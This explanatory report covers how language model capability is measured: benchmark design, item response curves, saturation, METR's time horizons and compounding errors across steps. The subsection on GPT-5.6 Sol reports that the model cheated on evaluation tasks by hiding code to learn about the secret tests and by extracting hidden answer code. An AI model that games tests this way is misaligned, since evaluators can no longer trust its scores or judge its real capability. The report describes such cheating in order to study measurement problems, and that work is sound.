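# Measuring language model capability by task difficulty, verifiability and context length

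## Capability, performance and the limits of a single score

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. It produces answers, essays and working code by repeating this step. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers, buyers and governments want to know what a model can do, and the usual way to find out is to test it and count the correct answers.

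A benchmark is a fixed collection of items that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Each item is a question or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported faults in popular Python software, and a model passes an item if its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

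The grader applies the scoring rule and can be code, another language model or a person. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends code where possible, because it is cheap and gives the same result every time. However, code may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Many recent tests evaluate agents. An agent is a language model together with a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. The score therefore measures the model and harness together, although press reports usually credit the model alone.

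### Performance and capability

Performance is what a model did in a test, while capability is what it can reliably do under stated conditions. Noam Chomsky drew a similar line in linguistics in 1965, between a speaker's competence and the speaker's performance on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the subject and another who knows the subject but fails from nerves. The paper argues that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only in the first case, so they doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value.

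A low score can also result from faults in the benchmark or the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the benchmark and the harness changed together, the two scores do not show how much each change contributed.

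Definitions of capability differ on whether it underlies performance or is a pattern in performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) also treats capability as something underlying the scores, which evaluators have to infer from varied performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items. It treats a single failed item as an observation, not as proof of a missing capability, because ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer could explain the failure.

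*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formalizes the condition using m(q, p), the model's score on question q with prompt p. The capability is present if the average of m over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline τ and remains so under small changes in wording.

In practice, an evaluator using any of the four definitions has to collect many results under varied conditions. The definitions differ when a model has failed under every prompt so far. On the "tried" account, the model may still have the capability, while on the pattern account there is nothing to report yet.

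Evaluators use elicitation, meaning the choice of prompts, tools and token budget, to bring out a model's best performance. (Tokens are the word pieces in which a model processes text.) *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A low score alone could reflect either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not reply in the format of a false-belief test, which examines whether the test-taker can follow a character's mistaken belief. The probabilities the model assigned to possible continuations may still have shown the relevant competence.

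Elicitation can also change which model scores higher. ShellBench tests agents on everyday office and household tasks, with models run in several harnesses. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but lost to it in Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of harness, though the harness made more difference for stronger models. A statement of capability that omits the harness is therefore incomplete, especially for those models.

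The definition should also specify a number for "reliably". Anthropic distinguishes between the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can discard bad drafts may care about the chance of at least one success, while a customer of an automated help desk may care about the chance that every attempt succeeds. On ShellBench, even the top model succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

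Independence is a strong assumption here. A model that always solves three quarters of the items and never solves the rest also averages 75%, but its three-out-of-three rate is 75% as well. Real data contain both patterns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a report by the US standards institute NIST, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of items: word problems about simple tables, and logical arguments to classify as valid or invalid. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logical arguments, and their results varied more between questions.

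### Difficulty, length and verifiability

Test items differ in three ways that matter for interpreting a score, though everyday words don't clearly distinguish them: how difficult the task is, how much text the model has to take in, and how hard the answer is to check.

Difficulty can mean task length, which is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. It can also mean reasoning depth, which is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the result of the one before. Checking 500 invoices for a missing signature takes a clerk hours, but the depth is only a step or two because no invoice depends on another. A chess problem may take a strong player ten minutes, but each move in the solution depends on the moves before it.

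The tasks that are hard for people may also differ from those that are hard for models. When NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions from the answers of 22 models, the estimates matched the question writers' own difficulty labels only weakly. This could be because models and people struggle with different questions or because the labels were poor even for people, and the data are not enough to tell which.

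"Length" is also ambiguous. It can mean task length, which is how long the work would take a person, or context length, which is the number of tokens the model receives as input. Finding when one lease expires in 400 pages of contracts involves a very long context, but a person with a search function could do it in a few minutes. The instruction "Write a chess program that beats a club player" is only nine words long, but the job may take weeks. The two lengths can still grow together, because during a long job the harness feeds the record of earlier steps back to the model. A mistake late in the job might therefore come from the work itself or from the amount of text in the context.

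Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check an answer, and how far competent checkers agree. It is separate from difficulty. Anthropic gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts scattered over the web, where questions are hard to solve but easy to verify. A research summary is harder to verify because experts may disagree on whether it is comprehensive, regardless of how long the work took.

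### Two models with the same average

An invented example with two dimensions, task length and verifiability, shows what an average can hide. Here, "uncheckable" means that there is no quick, agreed way to check the work. Scores on such work are less certain because they have to come from a panel of experts or something similar.

| Kind of task | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, checkable | Repair a function so that its tests pass | 95 | 65 |
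| Long, checkable | Rewrite a large program in another language with identical outputs | 65 | 60 |
| Short, uncheckable | Suggest the next experiment in a project | 55 | 60 |
| Long, uncheckable | Plan and carry out a year of research | 25 | 55 |
| Average, four kinds weighted equally | | 60 | 60 |
| Average, 70% short checkable tasks, 10% each of the others | | 81 | 63 |

With equal weights, the models tie. If short checkable tasks make up 70% of the test and the other three kinds share the rest equally, model A scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.1 × (65 + 55 + 25) = 81, and model B scores 63. If long uncheckable tasks make up the 70% instead, the order reverses, with A at 39 and B at 57, though neither model has changed. Whichever of the three averages it reads, a firm that wants small software repairs should choose A, and one that wants a research assistant should probably choose B.

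Published benchmarks lean towards the mix that favours A. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that most benchmarking so far has used relatively narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems. The journalist Timothy Lee similarly observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

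Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give the general form of the argument in *On the Measure of a Model*. Let ψ(h) be a model's average success on tasks of difficulty h. Two models can have the same overall mean but quite different curves, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A score based only on the mean is the same for both, and it cannot be used to predict what happens when the mix of difficulties changes. Dhar et al. conclude that an evaluation has to depend on the shape of the curve. The same reasoning applies to verifiability and context length.

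There is still a serious case for a single score. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index because their scores correlate strongly, even across subjects that seem unrelated. If a model that leads in one field usually leads in the others, pairs like A and B are rare and a single number loses little information. Epoch AI leaves open whether the correlation reflects a general factor or developers working on every field before each release. But existing benchmarks contain few long, uncheckable tasks, so the correlation is weak evidence about the bottom row of the table, where A and B differ most.

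### The logistic curve and saturation

An item response model treats each answer as the joint result of the model's ability and the item's difficulty. Psychologists developed the method for human examinations. Its basic form with one ability is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a, the discrimination, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and only the gap between them counts. Where they are equal, P is 50%, which is how *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) defines an item's difficulty. For a model of ability 2, an item of difficulty 1 and a = 1, the exponent is −1 and P = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. With a = 2 it would be 88%.

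Statisticians cannot observe model abilities or item difficulties directly, so they estimate both from a table of which model solved which item. Easy and hard items then carry different information, whereas plain accuracy, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, treats all questions equally. The same paper warns that "ability" in this sense applies only to the benchmark and test procedure used, and that tens or hundreds of models yield much less precise item estimates than the large samples of people who take human tests.

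The curve also gives a model with higher ability a higher predicted chance of success on every item, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, but real models do relatively well on different items. Model A leads on checkable tasks and Model B on uncheckable ones, so reproducing their scores takes a formula with more than one ability per model.

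The simple curve does explain saturation well, the state in which models solve nearly all the items that have a solution. On a test of 100 items, all of difficulty 0 and with a = 1, two models of abilities 4 and 5 have expected scores of 98.2% and 99.3%. The gap of about one point is smaller than the chance variation in such a test, so the weaker model will quite often tie or win. On 100 items of difficulty 4.5, the same models would score about 38% and 62%, a clear difference. An item measures a model's ability most precisely when its difficulty is close to that ability.

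*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that the top models' scores were more compressed on older benchmarks and less compressed on those with many items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks in one study showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The rate was only modestly lower for newer benchmarks, at 42.9% for those less than two years old compared with 54.5% for those more than five years old.

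A saturated benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones, and a developer can run it to check that an update hasn't broken anything. But it no longer registers improvement, which can be misleading. Anthropic recounts that Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests did not capture gains on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built new tests, which gave a much clearer picture of progress.

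When a new benchmark replaces an old one, scores on the two are not comparable, so they cannot be used to draw a long-term trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One remedy is to place items from different tests on a common scale based on how long they take humans to complete, as the evaluation nonprofit METR does for its time horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time). This approach still requires items that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated" and said that the organisation would have to design longer ones.

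## Task difficulty measured by human working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR uses these human times to predict how a model will do, whereas an item response model estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. The result is expressed in hours and minutes.

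### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, and its 2025 suite has 170 from three collections. The 66 shortest are single decisions that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from one minute to around 30 hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

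| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trades about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

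A program scores every task, and METR sets a threshold for success where the score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system counts as one task because each repair reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

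METR pays professionals in the relevant field to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The task length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

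The mean includes only successful attempts, which were 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench together. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the published times are too short. METR expects another error to make the times too long, because its testers know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

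METR then chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The model does six independent runs on each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff review to look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

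P = sigmoid(b(log2 h − log2 t)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

P is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. This is the item response curve from before, with log2 h as the model's ability, log2 t as the task's difficulty and b as the discrimination. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of the task length lowers the value inside the sigmoid by b. When t equals h, that value is zero and P is 50%. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve each time.

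An example model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an illustrative slope of b = 0.6. A 160-minute task is half the horizon, so the sigmoid's input is 0.6 and the chance of success is about 65%. On a 640-minute task, the chance is about 35%. The chance of success reaches 80% when the sigmoid's input is ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 4.96, the 80% horizon is 320 / 4.96, or about 65 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

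Higher standards of reliability shorten the horizon much further. For the same invented model, the 95% horizon is about 11 minutes and the 99% horizon about a minute and a half. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of progress, but people who need near-certain success still have no measurement of the 99% horizon itself.

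### What a horizon does not mean

A 320-minute horizon describes how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write a program in one go.

A model can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours. The model's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes in the first suite. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore waste money, because the task could be one that the model never solves.

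METR says that its two-hour tasks are best understood as work that would take two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. When working on faults in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon by the contractors' times might have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes by the maintainers' times.

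Very long horizons are harder to interpret. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's suite contained no tasks with repeated human interaction, so the data do not support one reading over the other.

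### The trend from 2019 to January 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR has not adopted an S-shaped curve because it sees no slowdown in the data. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the early points would give the fitted curve very different ceilings.

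In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
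| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's new time horizon estimate was 55% higher than the old one for GPT-5 and 35% lower for GPT-4, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024.

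The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new suite. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and that the update showed how important it is to define which tasks a suite should represent.

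### Why measurement fails at the top of a suite

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten 16-hour tasks, and a model solves seven of them. With a slope of 0.6, this 70% success rate implies a horizon of about 43 hours. If the model solves eight, the horizon rises to about 79 hours. If it solves seven but the slope is 1, the horizon is only about 29 hours. One more solved task or a different slope can therefore change the result by many hours, because the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

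In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the upper bound was difficult to set because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee could not tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

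In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) nonetheless took the result as evidence against her January forecast of a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. The interval by itself does not rule out a small improvement, because its lower end, 5.3 hours, is roughly where Claude Opus 4.5 stood in January.

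The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In TH1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Errors in these estimates directly affect the horizon. If experts estimate 40 hours for tasks that really take 20, a model that solves half of them gets a horizon twice as long as it should.

The statistical method also matters more there. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The figures in the table above predate the correction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

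Marcus argues, fairly, that the suite still had plenty of headroom at success thresholds of 80% or 95%. An 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous and which METR has more often timed with real people. But a higher threshold only postpones the problem, since a better model will eventually succeed on 80% of the longest tasks too.

#### Cheating and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice of how to score cheating created even more uncertainty. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted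 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. Counting these runs as failures gives a lower horizon than counting them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

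It is unclear whether a run in which the model cheats should count as a failure or a success. Counting it as a failure understates the model's capability if the model could also have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR adds that the prompts in the harness can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

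### The November 2026 suite

METR responded to saturation with a new suite, TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. They also state in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding.

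The longer tasks should help with saturation because strong models will fail some of them. Human times will still be uncertain, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same job is expensive, and METR has to rely more on estimates as jobs get longer. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an estimate that is double the true human time looks the same as 3.6 months of progress.

The reported doubling time falls between the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024 and the 131 days it found for models since 2023. The tasks had changed again, so these differences don't show that growth slowed or accelerated. All three figures indicate much faster growth than the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper.

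### How well human time tracks difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests the second assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It combines item response theory with a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI without relying on that assumption.

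The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat region, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizon estimates also predicted held-out data better than the standard ones did.

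In TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase that spans most of the flat region. Part of this roughly 17-fold increase probably required less improvement than a 17-fold increase would at longer task lengths. The flat region does not account for the more recent growth from one hour to many hours, because the relationship is close to linear in that range.

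Human working time can be an even worse measure of task difficulty outside software. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across several domains and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons. It also found that questions about longer videos were hardly harder for models. If the answer depends on one scene, a person has to watch the whole video to find it, but the reasoning required may be the same as for a short clip.

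METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model's time horizon applies only to a given kind of task. Even within software, human time may not capture everything that makes a task difficult. A longer task could be harder simply because it offers more chances to fail, which some researchers model as a constant risk of failure per unit of work.

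### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers.

According to METR, a program has to be able to score its tasks, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. METR also says that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a mistake severely.

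Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their performance improved at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks. They also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using that benchmark's own estimates of human time, and again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time.

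These results answer part of Witkin's criticism, because they suggest that clean tasks overstate the time horizon for messy work but not the rate of progress. However, even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically, so the comparison leaves out the work that differs most from the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues accept that growth could be meaningfully slower on the tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job, since they designed their experiments to detect only large differences in trend.

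METR says that its testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is better evidence that they are competent than that they are representative. The effect of a biased sample depends on whether the bias is the same for all tasks. If METR's testers take three times as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time is unaffected because a constant factor doesn't change the growth rate.

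Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about their extrapolation that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A tenfold error in the horizons would shift a date like this by 3.3 doublings, which is just under two years if each doubling takes seven months and about one year if each takes 3.6 months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would make progress look faster than it is. Witkin's criticism is strongest on this point, because METR has the fewest timed attempts on the longest tasks, and the horizons of the newest models depend most on those tasks. Timing more people from different backgrounds on long tasks would do more to settle this dispute than further argument about short tasks.

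### Comparisons with work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with data from real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for tasks inside Google. For OpenAI, he puts it at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's graph are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Those estimates are predicted from a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, not measured directly by METR.

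Part of the gap is expected, because company staff know their own projects and so finish the same job faster than METR's contractors would. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which could account for much of the gap, but not all of it. The rest could come from messier work, errors in the extrapolation or the way each company estimates task length.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, from March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these figures into rough horizons if one treats every task in a range as having the length at its logarithmic midpoint (about 2.8 hours for the first range and 5.7 for the second).

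| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents improved most on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are extrapolations from two points to much shorter tasks, and researchers may have given the agents harder work during the year. But the pattern agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend would predict. The pattern is also a reason to doubt that horizons at different levels of reliability will always grow together, as they have in METR's suites.

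Success also depended on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

### The expenditure horizon

METR has also proposed a measure that replaces time with cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The idea reflects METR's earlier tests, in which agents made quick progress on cheap, simple work but fell behind people as budgets and difficulty increased.

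METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

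Six models then started from a highly optimized version of the program, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original.

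The measure has practical advantages over a time horizon. It records the size of an improvement instead of only pass or fail, and it counts the cost of experiments, which can be a major expense in AI research. A model can solve every task in a suite, but it cannot reach the top of this test as long as further speedups remain possible. However, METR describes the human cost as very uncertain, and the contributors said most of their time went into ideas that did not work. If the true cost of a 1% speedup were $5,000 instead of $2,500, the same agent results would give longer expenditure horizons. The figures also come from a single project that people had already optimized for almost two years, so they are weak evidence of how agents would compare on a problem where easy improvements remain.

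## Reasoning depth and the build-up of errors over many steps

Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, but they also tend to require more knowledge and better planning. Human working time therefore does not isolate the difficulty that comes from the number of steps alone. To measure it, researchers build artificial tasks in which they can add steps and keep everything else the same.

### Setting the number of steps

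Puzzles are a common way to test reasoning over many steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses four puzzles in which the size determines the number of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. A program replays the model's moves and finds the first illegal one.

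A task can have many steps but little reasoning depth, because depth is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up 100 numbers takes 99 additions, but a group of people could add pairs at the same time, then add the results in pairs, and finish in seven rounds. A tester can force a chain of 100 steps by revealing one number at a time and asking for the total after each.

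### The independent-error model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent, it gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time follows from setting p^n = 0.5 and taking logarithms of both sides, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at 80% success.

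| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy achieves this, but adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can complete is growing exponentially.

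The same formula can also be used to make a pessimistic argument. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that the model produces text one token at a time). At any fixed error rate, a model will almost certainly fail at a long enough task. But a lower error rate allows longer tasks, and the formula sets no limit on how low the rate can go.

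The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Each assumption matters:

- If one step has a 50% chance of success and the other 68 are trivial, overall success is 50%, the same as for 69 steps at 99%. But adding hundreds more trivial steps would do no harm.
- If a model misreads the instructions in half of its attempts and makes no other errors, it succeeds about half the time at any length.
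- If a model gets 99% of steps right at first and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693.

### Errors in carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate execution (carrying out steps) from planning (deciding what the steps should be), using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

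The researchers first tested models of various sizes from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge.

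Contrary to the independent-error model, the models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers checked whether each turn correctly updated the model's own previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the growing amount of text, or from earlier mistakes making new ones more likely.

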